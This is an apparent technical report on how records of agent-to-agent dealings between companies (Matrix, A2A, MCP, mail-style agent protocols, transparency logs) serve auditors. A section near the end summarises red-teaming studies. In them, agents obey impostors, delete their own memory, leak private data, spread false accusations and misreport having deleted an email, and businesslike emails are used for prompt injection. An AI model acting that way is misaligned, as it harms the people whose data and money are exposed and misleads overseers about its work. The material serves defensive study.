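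*GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design that uses no arbiter. A removal cancels every change by the removed participant that the removal doesn't link back to. In the paper's example, an engineer's tablet is stolen, and the owner of a shared travel plan revokes the tablet's access. An update the owner had already received from the tablet stands, but one still on its way doesn't count. Backdating is pointless because a backdated event can never be among those the removal links to. But the rule gives a lot of power to whoever does the removing. If the airline could revoke the booking agent's access, it could apparently cancel an acceptance it had already received by issuing a removal that doesn't link to it. The signed acceptance would stay in the graph as evidence but have no effect.

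### State DAGs, and what Matrix has adopted

The developers planned Hydra in three phases, according to The Matrix Conference's *The Matrix State of the Union* (2025). Room version 12 was the first, and *Matrix Holiday Special* (2025) calls it the most important. State DAGs were due in early 2026 and finality in late 2026.

The State DAGs proposal, MSC4242, published in early 2026, would give the events that change a room's state their own directed acyclic graph (DAG). Like the event graph, this is a set of items with one-way links that never form a loop, and each state event would link to earlier ones. Servers would fetch all of these events instead of relying on snapshots, which would remove the shortcut behind the state resets. Dougal reports that fetching everything would add fewer than 100 events for 99.9% of rooms on matrix.org, so the shortcut had saved little. Features that change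 a room's state very often, such as group calls, would require servers to fetch more.

State DAGs would give an auditor a connected history of who joined, who left and who changed the permissions. A missing ban would leave a visible gap, as a missing message already does. A server could still backdate a new state event, though, by linking it to an old one.

As of early December 2026, Matrix includes only the first phase. Version 1.19 contains neither State DAGs nor an arbiter, and Dougal's talk for the 2026 Matrix conference describes the protection against backdating as still in development. Two companies that wanted an arbiter today could have the dispute service regularly post lists of the newest events as ordinary messages, and agree by contract to follow that order. The agreement would not affect how their homeservers calculate permissions, but a court could take it into account.

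### Real time and missing events

Backdating makes an event's time unreliable, but an auditor's findings about its source and content still hold. The acceptance created at 12:40 did come from a.example, and it does accept €180.

An event must be newer than the events it links to, because its creator needed their hashes. The acceptance must therefore be later than the offer, but nothing in it shows the latest time it could have been created. Only an event from somebody else that links to the acceptance can show that. If the dispute service had linked to it at 12:21, the auditor could place the acceptance between the offer and 12:21, provided that the service was honest and its clock was right. Without such a link, the auditor knows only that the acceptance existed by the time somebody received it.

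The links between events also can't prove that the record is complete. They expose gaps in the middle of the graph, but not a whole branch that both companies withhold. The convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes honest servers that exchange their events, and a company facing a lawsuit may stop doing so. The auditor can ask each server separately for the IDs of its newest events and compare the lists. A difference shows that at least one copy is missing something, but matching lists are evidence of completeness only if at least one of the companies had no reason to hide anything.

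## Agent protocols between companies and the record they leave, 2024 to 2026

Most protocols built for agents use ordinary web requests instead of mail servers or shared rooms, so one company's software connects directly to another's. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other.

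With MCP, a company puts a small server in front of a database, a calendar or a booking system. The server lists its tools, and an agent's software calls one by name and gets a result. If the airline offered flight changes this way, the booking agent would be the only agent involved. A2A is for cases where the airline has its own agent. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the calling agent sees none of the other agent's tools, memory or plans. The airline agent could receive a request through A2A and then use MCP to reach the airline's reservation system.

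A2A's developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A. That figure doesn't measure how much A2A traffic crosses between companies. Reid and colleagues found that traffic between companies was still rare for agents of any kind.

### Agent cards

The airline publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed path on b.example's website. The card lists the agent's name, skills and web addresses, and the kinds of credential callers must present. Only an agent that receives requests needs a card. The booking agent connects as a client and may have no public address, so the airline can't contact it unprompted, although it could by email.

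The airline may sign the card. To check the signature, the booking company's software puts the card into a canonical form, much as DKIM and Matrix do. It then fetches the public key from a web address given with the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. The software must also confirm that this address belongs to a trusted party, because an impostor could sign a false card and point to their own key.

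A saved card with a valid signature shows an auditor what the airline advertised but not what its agent later offered, because the signature covers only the card.

### The rebooking as an A2A task

The unit of work in A2A is a task. The rebooking could go like this:

1. The booking agent sends a message asking for a seat on the evening flight.
2. The airline's server creates a task and gives it a task ID and a context ID. The airline agent sets the task's status to "input required" and attaches its offer of €180.
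3. The booking agent accepts in a message that repeats both IDs.
4. The airline agent returns the ticket as an artifact, A2A's term for a result, and marks the task as completed.

These are the main fields of the acceptance:

```
{"message": {
  "messageId": "m-104",
  "taskId": "task-31",
  "contextId": "ctx-88",
  "parts": [{"data": {"accept": "offer-1",
                      "currency": "EUR", "cents": 18000}}]
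}}
```

A2A defines no signature for messages. The booking agent creates the message ID, as mail software does with a Message-ID, and no hash links the acceptance to the offer. If the connection breaks and the booking agent resends the acceptance, the airline's server may use the message ID to detect the duplicate, but it doesn't have to.

The context ID groups the tasks and messages of one conversation. If both companies log it, an auditor can match their records, which repairs part of what Reid and colleagues call the broken attribution chain. But the auditor can't tell from the ID whether someone has removed a message, and the airline's server may discard old contexts on its own schedule.

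Events in a task also have a definite order, unlike two crossed emails or a split event graph, because the airline's server keeps the task's status. If the airline agent withdraws the offer, it can mark the task as rejected. The server must then refuse any further message about the task, so an acceptance that arrives a second later gets an error. However, the airline alone controls that order. It could receive the acceptance first, mark the task as rejected anyway and return the same error, and the booking company could not prove it.

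### What the companies have to save

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the agent running a task decide which messages to keep in the task's history. It states that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". Results belong in artifacts, but a server may delete a finished task along with its artifacts. The sample servers in Ghumare's guide keep tasks only in memory, so a restart would erase them. The samples are for learning, but the protocol also allows a real airline to store tasks this way.

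For slow tasks, the booking company can register a web address, called a webhook, where the airline's server sends updates. The airline's server must try to deliver each update at least once. It may retry after a failure, and may stop after several failures. The booking company's server must acknowledge receipt with a success code.

The A2A specification doesn't require the booking company to save an update when it confirms receipt. Its server could confirm the message "seat booked", crash a moment later and lose it. Under email's rules, a server must not lose a message that way once it confirms receipt with a 250 reply. The booking agent can ask the airline's server for the task's current status, but only while that server still has the task.

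These updates are also poor evidence of who sent them. The airline's server typically authenticates an update with a secret token that the booking company chose, so the booking company could have written the update itself. The success code that the booking company sends back is unsigned too.

The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but doesn't define their contents, which leaves the auditor with two private logs again. The companies could use an extension, A2A's mechanism for optional features, to add a signature to each message, along with the hash of the message it answers. If the airline marked the extension as required on its card, its server would have to reject callers that didn't support it.

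### Who is calling?

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting, and asks why anyone wants to do so. The airline might want to know which company to bill, which copy of the agent went wrong, or whether the passenger agreed. A2A itself provides none of this information. The card only lists which existing authentication methods the airline accepts. One simple method, a secret API key, is no better as evidence than the shared keys of TLS.

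HTTP Message Signatures identifies the holder of a private key. Whether that holder is a company, a program or a person depends on who published the matching public key and what they said about it. The airline can still verify the signature after the connection closes if it saves the public key and the signed parts of the request, which should include the hash of the body.

Web Bot Auth applies these signatures to automated visitors to identify the company that operates them. The IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced an IETF working group for it on 23 October 2025. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes Web Bot Auth as cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. The operator publishes its keys on its own domain, and its software signs each request. The signature can be kept after the connection closes, but it is only required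 to cover details such as the destination and the period of validity. An auditor could then confirm that a.example's software contacted b.example, but not what it asked for.

Another IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), works on identifying running programs. When the booking company starts a copy of its agent, an identity service that the company trusts gives that copy a short-lived credential containing a name and a public key. The copy proves that it holds the matching private key either while setting up a TLS connection or by signing its requests. The TLS method leaves no signature over the messages, but signed requests can serve as evidence later if someone keeps them with the credential and the issuer's public key. These credentials could supply the identifiers for individual agent instances that Reid and colleagues recommend.

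OAuth identifies an agent acting on someone's behalf. The passenger logs in to the airline's website and permits the booking agent to change flights, and the airline's authorisation server issues a token for the agent to present with each request. With an extension called token exchange, the token can name both the passenger and the agent, and with another it can include limits such as a maximum fare. OAuth therefore comes closest to answering the audit question about authority.

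How long that proof lasts depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are signed statements that an auditor can still read after they expire. Others are random strings that only the issuer can interpret, so the auditor has to rely on the airline's records. Neither kind protects the text of a message, so a token that allowed the booking agent to spend up to €200 doesn't show that it accepted €180.

Decentralised identifiers, a W3C standard, can name a company, a program or a person. Each identifier leads to a document that lists its public keys. In a simple version, the document sits on a website, so the identity depends on a domain, as it does with DKIM. Signatures made with these keys can still be checked after the connection closes, but the auditor needs the document as it was when the signature was made. Some versions, though not the simple web one, keep a signed history of changes.

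### SAGA: permission from a central registry

*SAGA* (2025), by Syros, Suri and colleagues, instead uses a central registry to control who may contact whom. The paper calls this registry the "Provider", although it isn't necessarily the company that runs either agent.

The airline lists its agent in the registry, with the agent's address, some one-time keys and a policy on who may contact it. When the booking agent asks for the airline agent, the registry checks the policy and, if it allows contact, sends the address and a one-time key. The two agents use their keys to derive a shared secret. The airline agent then issues a token, encrypted with that secret, that limits how long and how often the booking agent may call. After that, the agents talk directly over TLS.

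SAGA's registry can help an auditor show that the booking agent obtained permission to make contact. It can also stop a misbehaving agent from getting new keys, though a token already issued works until it expires. But the offer and acceptance don't pass through the registry. The token can't prove them either, because both agents hold the secret that encrypts it and either could have created it. SAGA therefore leaves no shared record of what the agents agreed.

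### The IETF's session of July 2026

The IETF has been trying to work out what these protocols still lack. Its *Agentic AI communications* (2026) reports that an early side meeting in Montreal drew 125 people in person and about as many online, and argues that communication between agents needs standards because it often crosses organisations. In January, Raggett (2026) told a W3C mailing list that the proposed charter included a protocol for agents to work together, probably with A2A as its starting point.

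By July the proposal had changed. Its supporters now wanted a "session" protocol underneath A2A and MCP that would keep a conversation together when connections dropped, participants joined or people switched from text to speech. They also wanted a framework document explaining how the protocol fitted with existing work on identity and security.

They presented it in Vienna on 23 July, at a meeting to decide whether the subject deserved a working group. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still a draft, give the results of a non-binding show of hands:

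| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review documents? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people evidently wanted a group, but didn't want it to do the work described in its charter. Far fewer people offered to implement the result than to write about it, which is a warning for any protocol that competing companies would need to install.

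Several people questioned whether the session layer was needed. Mark Nottingham asked why the protocol should manage context when the agents at either end could do so. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already had a context ID, and Maxwell Gerber said that the next version of MCP would remove its own sessions. Ted Hardie suggested concentrating on how context passes between several parties that don't fully trust each other, which would be useful to an auditor. Companies already attach tracing labels to requests between their own services, but Brian Trammell noted that this works only in closed environments.

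Hardie also warned against confusing a label that links a request to a larger job with a token that authorises an action. In the rebooking, a context ID could show that the acceptance belonged to the passenger's trip, but not that the passenger had agreed to pay €180.

Naveed Ihsanullah raised the objection that matters most for audit. The charter listed auditability as a reason for the work, but an audit is useful only if somebody can still identify who was responsible for the agent after its sessions end and its credentials expire. The proposal left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, whose credentials identify a program while it runs. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat a durable owner as a missing building block, and the minutes record no direct answer.

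The passenger might dispute the fare three months later, long after the booking company had shut down that copy of its agent. The domain a.example lasts longer than a token, but it can change owners. A signed record that included the company's legal name and registration number would give the auditor a more reliable starting point, if someone independent had checked them.

It is unclear whether the group now has a charter. Its official page, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, read "Not chartered yet" in early July, before the session. The agenda of the IETF's November session on AUDIT, a separate effort on tracing what agents do, lists AGENTPROTO as related work but doesn't give its status. The draft charter put forward in July covered the session protocol and the framework. It called for authenticating agents independently of the users they represent, and excluded the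 security of agents' behaviour. The chairs invited changes after the vote on scope, so any final charter may differ.

### Compared with email and Matrix

| | Address | Storage the protocol requires | Lasting signature | Shared history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with DKIM | Mailbox at a domain | Each server keeps a message until the next accepts it or delivery fails | On each message, by the domain | None |
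| Matrix | User at a homeserver | Homeservers keep the room's events, subject to retention rules | On each event, by the homeserver | Event graph |
| MCP | Tool server's web address, or a local program | None for messages | None | None |
| A2A 1.0 | Web address on the agent card; clients need none | None for messages | Optional, on the card only | None, though the client can request the server's task history |
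| SAGA | Entry in the registry | Registrations, but not messages | On registrations, but not messages | None |

Signatures are probably the easiest difference in the table to fix. Two companies could add HTTP Message Signatures to their A2A traffic and get roughly the same evidence of source and content that DKIM provides. Storage requires a bigger change, because A2A assumes that the other side is available to answer. Chapman (2026) points out in *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* that many agents aren't, since devices sleep and operators switch agents off outside business hours.

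That draft, an individual proposal from August, would let messages wait in a queue until the agent returned. Chapman requires queued messages to survive a restart, as SMTP does for mail a server has accepted. The agent must also check each message again when it returns, and must not take a payment just because one was waiting. If the airline agent had been offline at noon, the €180 acceptance would still be in the queue when it returned, but the airline would need a separate approval before charging the passenger. Other designs from 2026 borrow more from email and give agents mail-style addresses.

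## Agents given mail-style addresses: designs and trials, 2026

The Agent Transfer Protocol, which Qiu and colleagues at Nankai and Tsinghua universities described in October 2026, gives each agent an address such as agent@a.example. The server for that domain sends, receives and stores the agent's messages, as a mail server does for a person. The address belongs to a "logical agent", the lasting role that outsiders deal with. The program that fills the role at a given moment is an instance, which its operator can stop, move or replace without telling outsiders. Hood (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, uses the same name for an unrelated proposal that starts from the shortcomings of HTTP.

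### How a message travels

Suppose the booking agent accepts the €180 seat over this protocol:

1. The running instance logs in to the server at a.example and submits the acceptance. The server discards any signature the agent has added.
2. The server puts the message into a canonical form and signs it with the domain's private key.
3. It looks up `_atp.b.example` in the DNS, which gives the name and port of the airline's server.
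4. The airline's server checks the message and saves it in the inbox of fares@b.example. Only then does it reply with the code 202, which transfers custody as email's 250 does.
5. An instance of the airline agent logs in and fetches the message when it is next running.

Neither agent has to accept connections from the internet, so both can run behind a firewall. If b.example lists several servers, a.example tries the next one only if it can't connect to the first, because two servers might otherwise accept the same message.

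The acceptance could look like this, with the signature shortened:

```
{
  "from": "agent@a.example",
  "to": "fares@b.example",
  "timestamp": 1796126404,
  "nonce": "acc-7f31",
  "type": "message",
  "in_reply_to": "offer-52c8",
  "payload": {"currency": "EUR", "cents": 18000},
  "signature": {"key_id": "nov26.atk._atp.a.example",
                "algorithm": "ed25519", "signature": "q1Xe…"}
}
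```

The signature covers every field except itself. Unlike a DKIM signature, it covers the recipient's address on the envelope. The receiving server also requires the key to belong to the domain in the "from" field, a match that email checks only through DMARC. As with SPF, a domain may publish a list of the network addresses that can send for it.

The nonce is a label that the sender uses only once. To stop replays, the airline's server rejects any message dated more than 300 seconds in the past or 60 seconds in the future, and stores the nonces it has seen in that window. The age limit also makes backdating harder, because the server would reject an acceptance written the next morning but dated noon the day before. But the 202 reply is unsigned, like email's 250, so it can't prove to an auditor that a message arrived.

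A signed answer from the airline, with the acceptance named in its in_reply_to field, would be better evidence of receipt. But that field contains a nonce rather than a hash, and a nonce has to be unique only within the five-minute window. The airline could therefore reuse one for a different offer, just as it could reuse an email's Message-ID.

### Ten workflow runs and a set of smaller tests

Qiu and colleagues wrote a working version in about 5,200 lines of code and tried it on a travel problem. A travel service, an airline and a hotel each had a domain, a server and an agent driven by the deepseek-flash model. The travel service's agent booked a flight and went offline, and the airline's agent then sent a notice that the flight had been rescheduled. The travel service's agent returned after about six minutes, collected the notice, changed the itinerary and booked a room for the new date.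 The hotel had joined in the meantime by publishing DNS records, and the other two domains didn't have to change any settings.

The same instance came back in five of the ten runs, and in the rest a new one took over on a different network address, with the old agent's credentials and its place in the inbox. All ten runs passed five checks against the companies' own data, including a check that the agent had processed the notice only once. The median run took about 407 seconds, of which the model took about 35 and the protocol roughly a fifth of a second. Most of the remaining time was the planned absence. The researchers debugged their prompts before they started counting runs, so the results show that the design can work but don't give a failure rate for agents in ordinary use.

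In a smaller test that matters more to an auditor, a separate program, written in a different language, rechecked the signatures on stored messages. In each of five rounds, it accepted all 20 genuine messages and rejected all 60 altered ones. The researchers never changed a key during the test, so the program could always fetch the right one, but an auditor checking the messages two years later probably couldn't.

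The researchers also sent eight kinds of malicious message, three times each:

- one with a forged signature;
- one with altered content;
- one signed with another domain's valid key;
- one from an unlisted network address;
- one with a false header about its source;
- a replay of an earlier message;
- one dated too far in the past;
- one dated in the future.

The server rejected all the messages. The third is the most telling case because its signature was mathematically valid, and the server detected the fraud only by comparing the domains. Each message broke a single rule, so the test confirms that the software enforces those rules but doesn't measure how well it would withstand an inventive attacker.

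Messages passing through two servers took a median of about 3.5 milliseconds, some 2.7 more than over a direct HTTPS connection. Everything ran on one machine, so the messages crossed no real network. The database was also in memory, so the figure excludes the time needed to write a message safely to disk. That step matters to an auditor because without it a power cut could erase a message that had already been confirmed. Putting the database on a shared disk hardly changed the median, but other users' activity made the slowest 1% of messages take seconds. Even that delay is tolerable for agents whose models take seconds to answer.

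### Messages that expired after five minutes

The replay rule has an awkward side effect. Because b.example refuses anything older than 300 seconds, a.example has no reason to keep trying after that, and it gives up at 290 seconds to leave a margin. The wait between attempts starts at one second and doubles, so a server that refuses connections gets attempts when a message is about this many seconds old:

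```
0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255   (next would be 511)
```

The last useful attempt therefore comes at 255 seconds. Qiu and colleagues made the receiving server refuse connections for 30, 240 and 270 seconds while the other server sent a message every five seconds. Every message arrived despite the two shorter outages. In the 270-second outage, three or four messages expired in each run and 54 or 55 arrived. The expired messages had all been sent in the first 15 seconds of the outage, so their last attempt came before the server was back. Once it was back, the other messages still had to wait for their next scheduled attempt, which took up to 125 seconds after the 240-second outage.

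Mail servers keep trying to deliver a message for days. Under the Agent Transfer Protocol, if a booking agent sends an acceptance to an airline whose server is down for ten minutes of maintenance, the message could be lost. The agent would get a failure notice only if it had requested one. Otherwise, its server drops the message and adds one to a counter. Companies that use the protocol for bookings should always request the notice.

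*Agent Transfer Protocol (ATP)* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an earlier specification by members of the same team, let servers retry for up to 48 hours but required recipients to reject any message more than 300 seconds old, so most of the retry period would have been useless. The October version removes this contradiction by having servers stop retrying sooner. A receiving server could instead store nonces for several days and accept messages up to that age, which would take some storage but let the protocol tolerate delays nearly as long as email does.

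The limit applies only between servers. Once a message is in the inbox, the agent can collect it until the receiving domain's retention period ends. In the tests, agents collected messages after ten minutes offline.

### Operators, keys and copies

The design assumes that the operators of both domains are honest. They hold the signing keys and can open the inboxes, so the booking company could write an acceptance in its agent's name, as it could with email. Li and colleagues list as a threat rogue servers that drop or delay selected messages. They recommend signatures and encryption against a compromised server, but these don't reveal that a message is missing.

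They also advise domains to replace their keys at least every 90 days and to keep the current, next and previous ones. An older key might then disappear from the DNS within a year. A domain can mark a stolen key as revoked, but the mark has no date, so an auditor can't tell from it which signatures came before the theft. Li and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who steals a long-lived key can forge old messages, and they leave a remedy to future work.

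No third party receives a copy of anything. After the 202 reply, a.example need not keep the acceptance, and b.example decides how long the airline's inbox keeps it. The protocol thus gives an auditor roughly what DKIM gives, plus a compulsory signature and a signed recipient, but it does not help the auditor establish that the record is complete.

### The same service built from A2A parts

Qiu and colleagues compare their protocol with an equivalent that two companies could assemble around A2A. Each would run an A2A service that is always on, a gateway and a queue that survives restarts. OAuth would control which agents may use the gateway, and HTTP Message Signatures would supply the signatures. The comparison is on paper, since the team didn't build this version. They find that it could do the same job once the two companies had settled some details:

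| Detail to settle | A2A combination | Agent Transfer Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where an agent's messages go | Each company's configuration decides | DNS leads to the domain's server, which finds the inbox |
| What a confirmation means | The companies must agree that it follows saving | The server has verified and saved the message |
| How long to keep trying | Each deployment chooses | Until the message is about 290 seconds old |
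| Whose key counts | The companies must tie keys to sending domains | The key must be in the DNS under the sender's domain |

Federation adds a ready-made agreement here, but a careful A2A deployment could produce evidence that is at least as strong. An airline and a booking company that already have a contract could quickly add these four rules to it. The ready-made agreement is more useful between companies that have never dealt with each other, like the hotel in the test. Federation and A2A can also be combined, because the Agent Transfer Protocol can carry A2A messages as its payload.

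A common standard may eventually settle some of these details. Qiu and colleagues report that the IETF has now chartered the AGENTPROTO group, whose status was uncertain after its July meeting, and that the charter includes recovery when intermediaries fail or participants cannot be reached.

### Sending the agent itself

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Transport Protocol*, also starts from SMTP, but the servers transfer the agent itself. The sending server packs up the agent's saved state, conversation history, unfinished tasks and a reference to its code, and the receiving server unpacks these and runs the agent. In Sharif's example, a payments agent in Britain has processed 650 of 1,000 invoices by the end of the working day. It then moves to a server in the Asia-Pacific region and continues from invoice 651.

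Relays can store an agent in transit, for 24 hours by default, and first retry delivery after five minutes. Each relay adds a signed entry with the time and the result of its checks, an improvement on email's unsigned Received lines. But each relay also re-signs the envelope, which has room for only one signature, so the relay's signature apparently replaces the sender's, though an auditor would want both.

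The receiving server decides whether to admit an agent based on its trust score, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the agent's behavior on earlier hosts. The server refuses agents with low scores and runs those with middling scores in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the system. But the score describes past behavior, and a message the agent has read since then may change what it does next. Sharif calls the execution of incoming code the most significant security concern, and requires servers to check the code's hash and log what each agent does.

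This design is better suited to a company moving work between its own offices than to the rebooking. If the booking agent moved to the airline's server, the airline might learn from its conversation history the most the passenger would pay. The airline would also hold the only log of what the agent did there. Sharif's August revision keeps the March draft's design and reports no tests.

### Agents with real mail and chat accounts

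The tests of the Agent Transfer Protocol used cooperative agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when people tried to mislead agents on ordinary accounts. Six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging, with email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. The team looked for individual examples of failure, so its results don't measure how often such failures occur. Newer models may also resist some of the same tricks.

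Several of the failures concerned identity. One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted it and followed orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions and to hand over administrative access.

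Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. A check by the server would be stronger because it would run even if the model failed to check the ID. The Agent Transfer Protocol includes such a check, which compares domains, but it would not help against an impostor with an account at the owner's domain if the agent looked only at the domain.

Agents also helped people whose identity was not in doubt but who had no right to the help. The agent Ash gave a researcher who pleaded urgency a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it, along with bank details, when asked for the whole email.

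Other attacks failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations on fake system commands, and another refused to forge the sender of an email. Two agents rejected an email from a stranger who claimed to be their real owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's accounts. They tried to verify their suspicion by asking the owner's Discord account, but the email had said that this account was stolen too, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer.

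*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines conversations in which a user claims to be the model's developer and the model correctly answers that it can't check. The user then asks the model to devise a test. The model writes the questions, marks the answers and declares the user verified, although nothing outside the conversation supports the claim. The paper concludes that software must never grant access to a tool on the basis of such a verdict.

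Permanent addresses also cause simpler problems. About ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments disabled one agent's mail server. In another case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Email's safeguard against looping failure notices doesn't stop two agents from replying to each other's replies.

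An agent's account of its own actions may also be wrong. Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only reset its mail program, and the email was still in the online mailbox. A domain signature would not have revealed the error, because it doesn't verify that a message's claims are true.

### Harmful messages with valid signatures

In a later experiment, a researcher again posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts within minutes. The email came from Ash's account, so a domain signature on it would have been valid. Recipients would have known which agent sent it but would have had no reason to believe the accusation.

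A server checks a message's signature before the model reads the message. The model then receives the message as text alongside its owner's instructions, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the model in material it was only supposed to read. Shapira and colleagues consider this a structural weakness of agents built on language models, one that remains "even if an authentication layer is layered on top".

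*LivePI* (2026) is a benchmark that uses a live Gmail inbox. The user asks the agent only to check the latest five emails and reply, but one of them, supposedly from a security team, contains other instructions. Anyone who owns a domain could send such an email with a valid DKIM signature and pass DMARC.

Attackers don't have to hide their instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes attacks that use short, businesslike emails to make an unauthorised reply seem natural, such as by asking whether "we're good to renew for another year". The airline could write to the booking agent, "Just confirming that the €240 seat is fine?" If the agent said yes, the answer would come from the right agent under a valid signature, and would cost the passenger €60 more than the original offer. Attackers can also refine their wording by trial and error. *AgentPhishing* (2026)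 takes emails that software has tuned against one model and tests them on that model and others, which matters if many companies build their agents on the same few models.

Protection has to come from limits that the model can't override. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) splits the work between two agents. The first reads the mail but can't send anything. It reduces each message to a fixed set of fields. A program validates these fields, and the second agent acts on them without seeing the original text. This would suit fare offers, which need little more than a flight, a currency and a price. But an offer of €240 would pass validation even if it exceeded the passenger's limit, so the booking company also needs an ordinary program that compares the price with that limit before its server signs an acceptance. The Agent Transfer Protocol leaves such decisions to the companies'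 own software.

Links need the same caution. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. When reminded of one, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. A signature on a message covers the address of any link in it, but the page at that address can still change. If the airline's offer links to its fare conditions, the signed message should include a hash of them, and the booking company should save a copy.

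A signature helps to assign blame for a manipulative message afterwards, although it can't protect the booking agent from one. If the airline's offer contained hidden instructions to accept any price, the signed original would show that they came from b.example. The booking company would have to keep the whole message, because the few fields its reading agent extracted would look harmless.

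## Records that an outsider can check without reading everything, 2013 to 2026

A signed original helps an auditor only if the company that holds it hands it over. The airline can leave the booking agent's acceptance out of its log, list its own withdrawal before the acceptance, or give the card company one version of the log and a court another. The booking company can manipulate its own log in the same ways, and checking the signatures does not reveal any of this.

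A transparency log is an append-only record that lets outsiders who hold only a few hashes detect removal, alteration or equivocation (showing different versions to different parties). With such a log, the auditor doesn't need full copies of both databases, which contain information about thousands of other passengers and which a company could alter before copying.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

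The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain, in which each step hashes the previous result together with the next entry:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1 + hash(entry 2))
h3 = hash(h2 + hash(entry 3))
```

If the airline gives the hash h3 to an outsider at noon, it can't later change any of the three entries without producing a different h3. Until an outsider has h3, the chain gives no protection against tampering, because the airline can alter an entry and recompute the hashes in seconds.

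Chains are also inefficient to check. Suppose the airline's log has a million entries and the acceptance is entry 400,000. An auditor who holds only the last hash has to recompute all 600,000 later steps, which takes about 19 megabytes of hashes.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, needs far less. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single hash called the root. With eight entries it looks like this:

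```
                 root
            /            \
          p                q
        /   \            /   \
       a     b          c     d
      / \   / \        / \   / \
     1   2 3   4      5   6 7   8
```

Each number stands for the hash of an entry, and each letter for the hash of the two values below it. The airline signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

If entry 3 is the acceptance, anyone with the tree can prove that it is there by handing over the acceptance and three hashes: number 4, a and q. The auditor calculates

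```
b    = hash(hash(entry 3) + hash(entry 4))
p    = hash(a + b)
root = hash(p + q)
```

and compares the result with the signed root. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the other entries except a few hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree, so a million entries need about 20 hashes (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). With SHA-256 that comes to 640 bytes. A billion entries need 30 hashes.

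A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the airline signed one root at noon, when the log had six entries, and another a minute later, when it had eight. The first root was hash(p + c), because c had no neighbour yet. The airline supplies p, c and d, and the auditor checks that hash(p + c) equals the old root and that hash(p + hash(c + d)) equals the new one. If both match, the first six entries and their order are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most about 21 hashes.

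Neither proof can show that a message was left out of the log. The airline can prove with 20 hashes that it logged the withdrawal, but it can't prove this way that it logged every acceptance it received.

### Certificate Transparency and witnesses

Web browsers have relied on such logs for years. When a browser connects to a.example, it receives a certificate in which a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to that domain. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any of them can issue one for any domain. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

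Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as an experimental specification in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, typically a day. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, and in 2015 Google found one for google.com that Symantec had issued during an internal test.

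A log can become inconsistent by accident, so an auditor who finds an inconsistency knows that something went wrong, but not that anyone cheated. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, left a log run by the company DigiCert with an entry that no longer matched its signed root. DigiCert couldn't repair the mismatch and stopped adding certificates to that log.

A consistency proof doesn't rule out equivocation. The airline could keep two complete trees, show one to the booking company and the other to the court, and prove that each had only grown. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove the deception, but only if someone obtained both and compared them.

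Independent witnesses can do this routinely. A witness keeps the latest root it has seen from each log, requests a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if that proof is valid. The auditor then accepts only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

Suppose there are five witnesses and the auditor requires four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. With n witnesses and k required signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. If the auditor requires only three signatures out of five, the log can continue while two witnesses are offline, but a single dishonest witness is enough to support two versions.

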